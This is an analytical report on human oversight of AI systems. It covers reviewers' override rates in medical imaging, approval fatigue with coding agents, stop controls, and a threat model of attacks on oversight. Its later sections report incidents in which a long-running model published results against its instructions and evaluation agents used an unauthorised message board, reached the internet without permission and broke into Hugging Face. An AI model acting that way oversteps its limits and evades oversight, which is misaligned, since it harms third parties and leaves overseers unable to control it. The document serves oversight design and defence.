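A medical director who tells the doctor to be more suspicious may see her catch 90% of the AI system's errors and conclude that oversight has improved, although the number of wrong results has more than doubled. The fewest wrong results come from a doctor who misses 40% of the system's errors, but that would be a poor choice if those errors are mostly missed diseases. If a missed AI error does five times as much harm as a wrong override, the doctor's present behaviour is the best of the three. The clinic has to decide how to weigh the two kinds of mistake before it can say how suspicious she should be.

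Unlike an instruction to be careful, better evidence can raise the doctor's hit rate while lowering her false override rate. Seeing more slices or an earlier scan helps her tell wrong outputs from correct ones more reliably. A clinic that changes its oversight tools should measure both rates, because if they rise together, the doctor may only have become more willing to override.

Langer and colleagues extend this analysis to unfair outputs, which requires choosing a standard of fairness first. The safety officer might require the AI system to miss the same share of disease in older and younger patients, or to give both groups the same share of needless referrals. A system can meet one standard and violate the other, so without a choice between them, nobody can say whether her objection to an output is a hit or a false alarm.

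### How people review AI output in experiments

Early research mostly concerned automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, in which participants in flight tasks followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. It also cites work from 2020 in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI system's wrong answer. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes the same problem among teachers. In a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, participants were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI system had given it.

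As AI systems improved, researchers became more concerned about people rejecting correct outputs. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI systems working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Adding people tended to reduce accuracy when the AI system was better, while combining the two tended to help when people were better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they are better evidence of how people use advice than of what present systems can do.

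Rieger and colleagues examine the same pattern in *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance* (2025). In-Mind summarises the finding, which Vaccaro and colleagues also report: people do better with a highly reliable aid than without one, but often worse than the aid would do alone. The article suggests that people want to contribute something, underestimate how accurate the system is, and trust human advice more than a machine's. The last reason is hard to reconcile with the teachers' greater leniency towards a supposed AI error. Perhaps the preference for human advice depends on the task, or on whether correcting the machine takes extra work.

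When an AI system is nearly always right, most of the outputs that look wrong to a doctor are correct. If she overrides them, she can reduce accuracy through ordinary mistakes, even if she doesn't distrust machines.

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, compared the effects of rejecting correct AI advice and following wrong advice in the same people. The 125 participants, who were radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees, looked for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Each read the same 50 cases in three separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the image. Rejecting correct advice hurt performance more and was associated with high uncertainty. The 2026 version has a more neutral title, *Examining Reliance Patterns on AI Advice in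 Medical Imaging*. Many participants were novices, so the balance could differ for specialists.

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)* (2026), thirty radiologists, emergency clinicians and radiographers from four NHS trusts read 150 head scans, first unaided and then with AI. With AI, they recognised 89.7% of the critical abnormalities, up from 82.8%, but correctly cleared only 78.9% of the scans without one, down from 84.5%. About two thirds of the study's scans were abnormal. If only a tenth of 10,000 scans were abnormal, the same changes would mean about 70 more abnormalities found and about 500 more false alarms. Many hospitals would accept the extra false alarms to find more life-threatening bleeds, but they would need staff to deal with the alarms.

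None of these experiments reproduces the conditions of a doctor who has worked with the same system for months. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most empirical work for using controlled, rather artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of oversight. Participants also tend to see far more AI errors than a doctor would in a year of routine work, which may keep them more alert. Some research studies supervision more directly. For example, Narayanan and Feigh's *Designing for oversight* (2026) investigates how dependence on AI and the abstraction of information affect people who supervise decision-making teams.

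### Do explanations protect against wrong advice?

Vendors often offer explanations to remedy automation bias. Spitzer and colleagues tested explanations with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description of the case and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked without AI. GPT-4 gave the other three groups either one diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the control group. The other two groups were not statistically significantly more accurate than the control group in the main comparison.

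Part of this benefit may come from more accurate advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained in an analysis that controlled for this difference. The advantage was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues considered only cases in which every format was right or every format was wrong, but this also removed cases in which AI support had made a larger difference.

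The most important cases for oversight are those in which the AI system was wrong. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of these cases when the system gave step-by-step reasoning, and in 30.6% when it gave a plain diagnosis with a faulty supporting remark. When it gave the list of five diagnoses, they did so in as many as 80%, perhaps because a list looks complete and doctors stop thinking about diagnoses that are not on it. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify the model's errors. Their figures support this relative to a list of five diagnoses, but not relative to a plain diagnosis.

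The radiologists also rejected about 9% of the correct diagnoses that came with sound step-by-step reasoning. If the eye doctor had the same rates, catching 70% of errors and wrongly overriding 9% of correct outputs, the clinic would end up with about 980 wrong results, more than twice as many as without review. This calculation does not predict the clinic's results, because the study used diagnostic puzzles from a medical journal and a model that was wrong far more often than 4% of the time. But it is a reason to check how often an AI system errs before assuming that a gain in accuracy in one setting will carry over to another.

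Other studies also found that explanations gave little protection against wrong AI advice. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports that, when the AI advice was wrong, physicians reached the right diagnosis only 23.6% of the time with local explanations, which mark the suspicious area of an image. They did so 26.1% of the time with global explanations, which show images from earlier cases for comparison. Physicians tended to trust both right and wrong AI diagnoses more quickly with local explanations. Cecil and colleagues (2024) reported a similar finding for hiring decisions in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*.

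Explanations may even make an error more convincing. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* raises this concern in describing an experiment in which six radiologists read 200 mammography examinations unaided, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps showing which regions had influenced the result. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted 30% of the AI recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible. Because only six radiologists took part, the experiment is better evidence that the danger exists than of how large it is.

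In the head-CT experiment by Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, explanatory annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, especially on difficult cases with bleeding. They did not save reading time. Clinics therefore have good reason to try annotations if their doctors reject too many correct outputs, but should look for another remedy if their doctors accept too many wrong ones.

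Tim Miller (2023) proposes decision support that presents evidence for and against the diagnoses the doctor is considering, rather than recommending one. This would make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. But the evidence may also be misleading if it comes from the model that misread the scan.

### Training and the loss of skill

Training can target the specific mistakes overseers make. ZenML's *Engineering Human-AI Interaction for High-Stakes Exam Proctoring* (2026) summarises a case at Duolingo, whose proctors watch for cheating in remote English exams with the help of AI alerts. The proctors accepted half of the false alerts that the company had deliberately inserted. Duolingo then redesigned the interface and changed its guidelines to stress that an alert is preliminary and needs independent evidence from the video. Afterwards, proctors rejected 71% of the false alerts. This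 account is second-hand and doesn't separate the effect of the new guidelines from that of the new interface. The result would also be less impressive if proctors had begun to reject more genuine alerts. Still, an instruction to find independent evidence gives overseers a specific action to take, which a warning about automation bias does not.

An eye clinic could train doctors on scans whose correct diagnosis is known. Each doctor would judge a mix of correct and wrong AI outputs, then see which ones she had misjudged and what she had overlooked. The mix should include plenty of correct outputs, or she will learn to override everything. The training would also teach her where the AI system tends to fail, which participants in the grading workshops considered one of their main needs.

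But daily work with AI may erode what the doctor learned in the initial training. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* connects this problem to the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more capable an automated system is, the less practice people get, and the less prepared they are for the rare cases when they must intervene. The paper concludes that overseeing AI itself degrades the abilities that oversight requires.

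Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of this among endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could account for part of the decline. It also measured how well doctors found growths on their own, not how well they caught an AI system's mistakes, but an overseer needs to be able to find growths to catch those mistakes. If the eye doctor's hit rate fell by the same proportion, from 75% to about 59%, the clinic would have roughly 355 wrong results a year instead of 292, and her review would lose most of its benefit.

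Regular practice without AI is the obvious response, although there is less direct evidence that it works than that the problem exists. It is also ethically difficult, because patients whose scans the doctor reads without AI might receive worse care. The clinic can avoid this by letting her read the scan without AI and then showing her the AI output before she sends the report.

### A judgment before the AI output

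This arrangement protects the doctor's independence as well as her skill. If she records a diagnosis before seeing the AI output, the output cannot influence her first reading, and the clinic can see every case in which the two disagree. But she may still cling to her own answer afterwards. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic support in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but did little if they came later. A clinic that has doctors record their own diagnosis first, then leaves them to decide alone how to use the AI's suggestion, may therefore lose much of the benefit of the AI system.

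One solution is for the overseer not to have the final choice when she and the AI system disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares the usual arrangement, in which the AI system advises a person, with combining independent human and AI judgments, and reports that combining them improves accuracy. Its "hit rate" is the share of correct advice that people accept, not the share of errors they catch.

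In the eye clinic, a second doctor could settle disagreements between the first doctor and the AI system. If the first doctor misdiagnoses 8% of scans when she reads them alone, and her mistakes are independent of the AI system's, then each year exactly one of them will be right on 1,136 scans, or four to five a day, and both will be wrong on 32. To improve on the present 292 wrong results, the second doctor has to settle about 77% of the disagreements correctly. Always siding with the AI system would settle 68% correctly, since it makes half as many mistakes as the first doctor, so he has to add some judgment of his own but doesn't need to be exceptional.

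In practice, a blurred or unusual scan is likely to mislead both the doctor and the AI system, so they will both be wrong on more than 32 scans. They will often give the same wrong diagnosis, and then no disagreement will alert anyone to the error. Reading every scan in full also takes the first doctor longer than checking a suggestion. The clinic could start with one day a week, or about 2,000 scans a year. That would give the doctor regular practice and show how accurate she is without AI, which the clinic needs to know to test for synergy.

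## Making sure overseers can intervene in time

An overseer who has recognised a wrong output still needs an intervention that takes effect before the output causes harm. The four conditions cover her own ability to act, but Gaube and colleagues also require the intervention to be feasible. This depends on how much time, effort and money it takes, how often she has to repeat it and what damage it could do. A safety officer may have full authority to suspend an AI system and still hesitate if 40 patients are waiting and nobody has planned how to read their scans without it.

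### From correcting one output to stopping the system

Interventions range from changing one result to halting everything. In the eye clinic, they could work like this:

| Intervention | Who has the authority | Control | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one output | Doctor who reads the scan | An edit that replaces the diagnosis everywhere, including in the referral office | Her own diagnosis |
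| Refuse to use an output | Doctor who reads the scan | A way to finish the report without any AI result | Reading the scan unaided, or repeating it |
| Escalate | Any member of staff | A named person on duty and a deadline for the reply | A rule for what happens if nobody replies |
| Restrict the system | Clinical safety officer | Settings that switch it off for one disease, scanner or patient group | Unaided reading of the excluded scans |
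| Suspend the system | Clinical safety officer | A switch that blocks new analyses at every workstation | A plan for reading all scans in order of urgency |
| Stop the system | Anyone who sees immediate danger | A control that interrupts work in progress | A safe state and a list of unfinished cases |

A doctor has to know the right diagnosis to correct an AI system's output, but to refuse it she only needs to know that she can't trust it, for example because the scan is blurred. If the software won't let her reject a diagnosis without entering another, she may end up guessing.

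Escalation moves the decision to someone else but doesn't help the patient in the meantime. The clinic could set a rule that he gets his referral if no senior colleague has replied by the end of the day.

A suspension keeps the AI system from taking on new scans, whereas a stop interrupts its current work. The difference matters little for a single scan but a lot if the software is halfway through sending a batch of referrals. The stop control has to work even when the rest of the system is faulty or under attack, and whoever is on duty needs access to it even if their usual login fails.

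Restricting or suspending the system shifts work to the fallback, which can handle only so much. If a doctor takes nine minutes to read a scan unaided, 40 scans take six hours. A doctor with four hours can read 26 and has to postpone the other 14 or send them elsewhere.

Suspending the AI system can also reduce accuracy. Suppose again that the doctor misdiagnoses 8% of scans when she reads them alone, but only about 3% of results are wrong when she reviews the AI output. If her hit rate and false override rate stayed the same, suspending the system would reduce the number of wrong results only if the system was wrong on more than 26% of scans. A fault in one scanner could push the error rate above that level for its own scans while barely changing the clinic's average. In that case, it is better to suspend the system only for that scanner. But the calculation assumes that the doctor catches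 new errors as often as old ones. After a faulty software update, nobody knows whether she does, so the safety officer has good reason to suspend the whole system first and narrow the suspension after finding out which scans are affected.

### Stopping is safe only if a safe state exists

Article 14 calls for a safe state, a condition in which the halted system does no further harm. This is easy for the retinal system, because if it stops in the middle of an analysis, the doctor can still read the images herself. The safe state has a time limit, since a patient with fluid under his retina cannot wait for months, but the clinic has hours or days to organise the fallback.

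Switching off a self-driving car's driving system while the car is moving would leave it without a driver. Braking to a standstill isn't always safe either, since the car may be in a tunnel or in the fast lane of a motorway. The safe state is usually a parked car out of the way of traffic. The car has to drive there, so enough of its steering, brakes and sensors must keep working after a fault. An overseer in a control room can trigger this manoeuvre only if the manufacturer has built it in. Handing control to a passenger is a poor substitute, because a passenger might need ten seconds to look up and take the wheel, and a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels 280 metres in that time.

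*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may be ineffective when AI agents take consequential and irreversible actions. For example, stopping an agent doesn't recall the emails it has sent. An agent that halts while moving patient files may also leave two incomplete sets, so it needs to be able to finish or reverse the current step before stopping.

### The time budget for stopping an agent

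Suppose that an agent takes an action every 2 seconds. A monitoring tool needs 5 seconds to raise an alert, a person needs 60 seconds to respond, and the agent needs 3 seconds to stop. The number of actions it takes in the meantime is

(5 + 60 + 3) ÷ 2 = 34.

The person's response takes up most of this time. Cutting the alert time from 5 seconds to 1 would prevent two actions, while halving the response time would prevent 15. If the person is at lunch and responds after ten minutes, the agent takes 304 actions. If the monitoring tool can pause the agent automatically and let the person decide whether it may resume, the agent takes only 4. Ten agents working in parallel would take ten times as many actions in each case. These figures depend on the tool recognising the first harmful action, which may be the most optimistic assumption in the calculation.

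Whether 34 actions are too many depends on what they can do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents built on the company's Claude models and classed 0.8% as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, there is about a 24% chance (1 − 0.992³⁴) that at least one of 34 actions is irreversible. This estimate is rough because Claude itself classified the actions and a malfunctioning agent may not behave like an average one.

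### The load of prior approval

An organisation could avoid this delay by having a person approve actions before the agent takes them. But if the agent makes 500 requests a day and each takes 90 seconds to judge, the overseer needs 12.5 hours. To judge them all in an eight-hour day without a break, she would have to spend less than a minute on each. If the job is only supposed to take her two hours, she would have about 14 seconds for each.

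At one action every 2 seconds, the agent takes 14,400 actions in eight hours, so even 500 requests would cover only a small part of its work.

Coding agents already ask software developers for permission to run commands or change files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

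Requiring the testers' approval on top of the automated check would have caught only six more dangerous commands, raising the total from 937 to 943, while 110 would have got past both. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. People might also look more carefully at a few requests flagged by a check than at a constant stream. Anthropic, which benefits when its agents run for longer without interruption, used these results to justify making the automated check the default for many customers in August 2026. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that such a check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still misses 11% of the dangerous commands.

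Many users switch off approval requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. Anthropic found in February that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring and stepping in. That is plausible, although users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, so the interruption rate measures steering as well as the prevention of harm. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, so an overseer who needed 68 seconds to halt the agent would have been too late for more than half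 of all turns.

Users are more critical of plans than of single actions, and reject 39% of the plans that agents present for approval. Some of these rejections must be matters of taste, but a plan at least shows what the agent is trying to achieve. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, found that they oversee agents by setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the results. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, so practice elsewhere may differ.

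### Why current agents are hard to oversee

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that when human oversight of agents fails, the fault lies mainly in how developers and organisations design and use them. Someone who works with an agent has to pursue her own goal while authorising the agent's actions, checking its results and foreseeing what could go wrong. To judge a request properly, she needs to know the agent's plan, what it has done so far and which tools it is using. This information is long, appears faster than she can read it and is scattered across several components. The agent's design determines what it shows her and when. Frequent requests tire her, and automation bias makes her more likely to accept what the agent proposes. Because she mostly approves requests, she also gradually loses track of the situation.

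The paper describes a feedback loop that could make this worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version, tired users' approvals will reward confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve without careful checking. The paper infers this risk from related research, and no one has measured the effect in deployed agents.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts. Anthropic's figures on interruptions partly support the objection, because experienced users do change how they supervise. But Anthropic's testers got worse at refusing dangerous commands as a session went on, so practice in answering requests doesn't seem to be enough.

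Mitchell and colleagues recommend giving overseers fewer and better decisions to make. Developers can limit what an agent may do without approval, group related actions so that a person can review them together, and offer alternatives instead of a single proposal to accept or reject. Organisations can give staff breaks and rotate them between tasks, and an agent that runs for days needs overseers who work in shifts. If the 500 daily requests were grouped into 50 batches of ten and each batch took five minutes to review, the work would take a little over four hours instead of 12.5. The agent would have to hold back the actions in a batch until the overseer had seen them, or be able to undo them.

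### Which actions to approve, watch or bar

The time budget and the approval load together suggest how to sort an agent's actions. Suppose the eye clinic uses an agent to manage appointments and letters.

Overseers can monitor an agent without approving each action if they can stop it before serious harm occurs and undo what it did in the meantime. For example, a scheduling agent can look up free appointments, draft letters and move routine check-ups without asking. If it makes 34 mistakes before someone stops it, staff can correct them in an afternoon, though the work will be tedious.

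Prior approval is necessary where a single action could do lasting harm, such as sending a patient his diagnosis or cancelling an urgent appointment. But approval protects patients only if the reviewer gets few enough requests to judge and has the information needed to judge them. If 0.8% of the agent's 14,400 daily actions are irreversible, it will make about 115 requests a day, which take almost three hours to review. One person could oversee one such agent, perhaps two, but reviewing requests from three would take more than a working day.

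The clinic should bar the agent from an action if one mistaken approval would be intolerable, if nobody could judge the request in the time available, or if the agent's work never requires the action. These actions include deleting scans, sending patient records to unknown recipients and switching off the activity log. Similarly, Anthropic's automated check is never supposed to approve sending code or passwords to outside destinations. A user who wants to do this has to leave the mode that uses the check or run the command herself, so she can't allow it by reflex.

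*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It adds that organisations can relax the approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. That seems right only for the kind of action the agent has proved reliable at. An agent that has moved a thousand routine appointments correctly has given the clinic little evidence about how it would handle urgent ones.

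Sorting actions one by one can also miss problems, because a series of permitted steps can lead to a result nobody would have permitted.

### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI ran into this problem with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a limited number of staff used the model under monitoring and saw unwanted behaviour that pre-deployment tests had not revealed. OpenAI then paused internal use. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to keep to its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false.

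Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after access resumed.

In this case, the overseers had the knowledge and power to intervene. They were watching a small deployment, and because it was internal, the pause left no customers without a service. But they couldn't undo everything. The model had posted a result on a public website despite instructions to share it only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the result and used it in their own work. Publishing is therefore a good candidate for a ban or a prior-approval requirement. OpenAI gives no dates for the first incident or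 the pause, so outsiders can't tell how quickly its staff reacted.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 20 July 2026, the day it published that account, OpenAI found evidence that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The sequence of events below comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report, and the details for 27 June come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

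| Date | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response remained unaware of the board and its significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents | On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
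| 5 July | An internal service had failed the day before under heavy use by agents | The security team repaired and later rebuilt the service, and evaluations resumed |
| 11–13 July | They did not know that agents were breaking into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual account activity led them to the agents and then to Hugging Face | They stopped the evaluation runs, blocked the evaluation and contacted Hugging Face |

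On 27 June the on-call staff knew that agents were behind the activity and could have stopped the evaluation. Stopping would have delayed the research, but no patient or passenger depended on the result. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. In July the people in charge of the response also had the power to act, but they did not know what another team had seen six weeks before.

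The delays were also far longer than the 60 seconds a person might take to answer an alert. Two weeks passed between the alert of 27 June and the break-in, and another eight days passed before an alert exposed it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. The company already had tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be optimistic, because the company improved the monitoring with hindsight from the investigation. An earlier alert would also have achieved little if staff had again decided to carry on.

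OpenAI stopped the models in several steps. After blocking the evaluation on 20 July, it reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the incident. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. On 29 July, according to the technical report, it shut down one more version from the same family, which had seen little use. An organisation that runs many copies of a model needs an up-to-date list of them to be sure it has stopped them all.

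OpenAI now expects staff responding to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the on-call staff on 27 June would have needed a reason to continue rather than a reason to stop, if the alert had been classed as that severe. OpenAI also says it is clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve a restart.

An agent can do a lot in thirty minutes, even if that is short compared with an incident that lasted for weeks. An agent that acts every 2 seconds takes 900 actions in half an hour. At that rate, the 700 agents that Forlini reports took part in the attack would take 630,000. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown automatic for severe problems. That suits an evaluation, where a false alarm wastes some research time. In a moving car, a false alarm could cause a crash, so the car would have to drive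 to a safe place before shutting down.

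## Working out how a security breach would defeat oversight

A stop control that works every time staff test it may still fail when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. Ditz and colleagues look for such weaknesses with a threat model, as security engineers would for any software. They treat human oversight as an IT application, diagram how information moves through it, list what needs protection, and ask what could go wrong at each point.

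Potential attackers include criminals who want a ransom, foreign states, disgruntled employees, and AI agents that try to evade their own overseers. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, although they were not targeting their own overseers.

### Oversight drawn as an IT application

The diagram has six elements: the users, the AI system, the overseers, the oversight tools, the overseers' superior and an outside advisory board. Arrows show what information passes between them. In the eye clinic, one arrow represents the AI system's suggested diagnosis to the doctor, and another represents the medical director's instructions. For each arrow, an analyst can ask what would happen if the information were false, missing or visible to the wrong person. For example, if someone falsified the advisory board's treatment guidelines, the doctor could make the same mistake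 with every patient who has the disease, even if the AI system and her workstation worked properly.

The conversation between doctor and patient bypasses both the AI system and the oversight tools. An attacker who controlled everything on the doctor's screen still couldn't stop the patient from telling her that straight lines look bent. A clinic that saved time by having patients type their symptoms into the same software would lose this protection.

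Ditz and colleagues also mark five boundaries where authority changes. Messages that cross such a boundary deserve attention because the recipient may obey an instruction without being able to check its source. For the clinic, they identify five points where an attack could enter: the patient in front of the scanner, the scanner's controls, the doctor's login, the superiors who give her instructions, and the clinic's network. A clinic that left security entirely to its network administrator could easily overlook the patient and the superiors.

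The list of assets, meaning the things that need protection, begins with the overseers' credentials and the users' data. It then adds the three standard goals of information security: confidentiality (only authorised people can read the data), integrity (nobody has improperly changed the data or the system) and availability (both are there when people need them). Unusually, it also treats the four conditions of effective oversight as assets. A conventional audit might pass the clinic because its data are secret, unaltered and available, even though someone has bribed the doctor.

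### The six STRIDE categories

Ditz and colleagues search for threats using STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced at Microsoft in 1999. Its name comes from the initials of its six categories. For each category, the table lists the conditions and other assets that Ditz and colleagues consider at risk and the safeguards they propose.

| Category | Conditions damaged | Other assets at risk | Proposed safeguards |
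|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (impersonation) | Self-control | Credentials, confidentiality, integrity | Training, encryption, intrusion detection |
| Tampering | Epistemic access | Integrity, user data | Transparency, red teaming |
| Repudiation (untraceable action) | All four | Credentials, user data, confidentiality, integrity | Red teaming, transparency, training |
| Information disclosure | None directly | Credentials, user data, confidentiality | Encryption |
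| Denial of service (loss of service) | Epistemic access, causal power | Availability | Network management, intrusion detection |
| Elevation of privilege (gaining excess authority) | Causal power | None listed | Red teaming, transparency |

Intrusion detection monitors computers and networks for signs of an attack, and network management filters out hostile traffic. Transparency here means knowing a system's components and training data. In red teaming, an independent group plays the attacker to find weaknesses.

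In the eye clinic, an impostor could open patients' scans and change reports under the doctor's name. Tampering could make the AI system misread certain scans, or make the doctor's screen show something other than what the scanner recorded. If someone could act without leaving a trace, the clinic might find a false diagnosis but be unable to tell whether the doctor, a colleague or an intruder had entered it. A leak would expose patients' health data, and an outage would leave the doctor without her oversight tools. The AI system could also gain more access than it should have. In Ditz and colleagues' example, it is allowed to store its own images and results in the clinic's archive, but a breach could let it reach other patients' records.

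That example mainly threatens confidentiality, which the table's last row omits. The tampering row is also incomplete, because it lists only epistemic access. The doctor loses epistemic access if somebody alters what the AI system sends her, but she loses causal power if somebody alters the commands she sends back. The first version of the study, from September 2025, draws this distinction, but the later table doesn't. So the clinic should use the table as a list of things to consider and work out the consequences for its own equipment.

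The four conditions also fit some threats awkwardly. Ditz and colleagues count impersonation as a loss of self-control. But Sterz and colleagues define self-control as being able to decide and act for oneself, and a doctor whose password has been stolen can still do both. The clinic, however, can no longer be sure that she did everything done in her name. Bribery is a poor fit for STRIDE, which was designed for software. A bribed doctor logs in with her own password, uses only the rights she has, and leaves a complete record. The table lists fitting intentions only under untraceable action, so a clinic that worked through the categories mechanically could miss her.

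Disclosure doesn't itself damage any of the four conditions, but it can lead to damage later. Someone who obtains the doctor's credentials can impersonate her, and someone who learns a secret about her can use it to pressure her.

### Oversight becomes less accurate

According to Ditz and colleagues, an attack can make oversight less effective, disable it, or turn it into a means of increasing the risk. Which of these happens matters greatly to the clinic's patients.

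Suppose that falsified information reaches the doctor's screen for a whole year and cuts her hit rate from 75% to 10%, while her false override rate stays at 2%. She corrects 40 of the AI system's 400 errors and misses 360. She also introduces 192 errors, so 552 wrong results remain instead of 292. The clinic would have had 152 fewer wrong results if nobody had reviewed the output. The records still correctly show that she reviewed all 10,000 scans.

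The breach would change one figure in the clinic's statistics, the number of times the doctor overrides the AI system, which would fall from 492 to 232 a year, or from about ten a week to fewer than five. A safety officer might notice the drop within a month or two, but she could easily mistake it for a sign that the system had improved, since that would also give the doctor less to correct. A steady number of overrides would not rule out a breach either. If the false information also misled the doctor into 260 more wrong overrides, the yearly total would stay at 492 while the number of wrong results rose to 812.

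A shorter breach can also do net harm. At the 10% hit rate, each month of falsified information adds about 22 wrong results, while the doctor's review prevents 108 in a normal year. About five months would therefore cancel the year's benefit.

Unless the clinic discovers the breach, the doctor will seem to have become careless, and she may take the blame for errors that the falsified information hid from her.

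### Oversight stops

An attack on the clinic's computers could shut down the oversight tools while leaving the scanner running. Ditz and colleagues point out that the scanner can work in isolation, so emergency examinations could continue, but without effective oversight. If the clinic passed on all AI output without review, it would have about eight wrong results a week instead of six. A visible outage of a few days would therefore do little harm to accuracy, as long as the AI system was working normally. It would be much more dangerous if the attacker had also made the AI system unsafe.

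The clinic could instead stop using the AI output until the tools were back, provided the doctor could still view the images. But at 26 unaided readings a day, 70 patients would be waiting by the end of the week, some of whom might have fluid under the retina.

Oversight can also stop without anyone noticing. Suppose the doctor's corrections never reach the reports, but her screen confirms each one. Ditz and colleagues warn that such false confirmations create an illusion of control. The doctor would keep finding errors and pressing the override button, but all 400 wrong AI outputs would still reach patients. That is the same number as with no review, because her wrong overrides would be lost along with the right ones.

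### Oversight becomes a means of harm

An override lets a doctor change any report, whether or not the AI system was wrong. At most, the AI system's 400 errors get through if she stops catching them. But somebody who misuses her override can falsify any of the 10,000 results, including the 9,600 that were correct.

An attacker would rarely want to falsify every report, because he needs only one to harm or blackmail a patient. It makes no difference to the patient whether the false diagnosis comes from a malicious doctor, a bribed doctor, or a stranger using a doctor's account.

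The power to suspend the AI system carries the same danger. Whoever controls the safety officer's account can switch the system off on a day when the clinic has no doctor to spare for unaided reading. In a moving car with no safe way to stop, a hostile stop command could kill the passengers.

### When insecure oversight is worse than none

An attacker who only switches oversight off leaves the clinic where it would have been without oversight, apart from the doctor's wasted time. Insecure oversight leads to a worse outcome than that only if someone can use the overseers' authority to do harm, or if other people have dropped their own precautions because they relied on the oversight.

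The clinic has 400 wrong results when an attacker blocks the doctor's overrides, and 552 when he falsifies what she sees but her overrides still take effect. The difference shows how an attacker can use her authority to do more harm. A reviewer who could only send comments to a colleague would be less useful in normal times but also less dangerous during a breach. The right to look at patients' scans is also a form of authority, and somebody can abuse it without changing any diagnosis.

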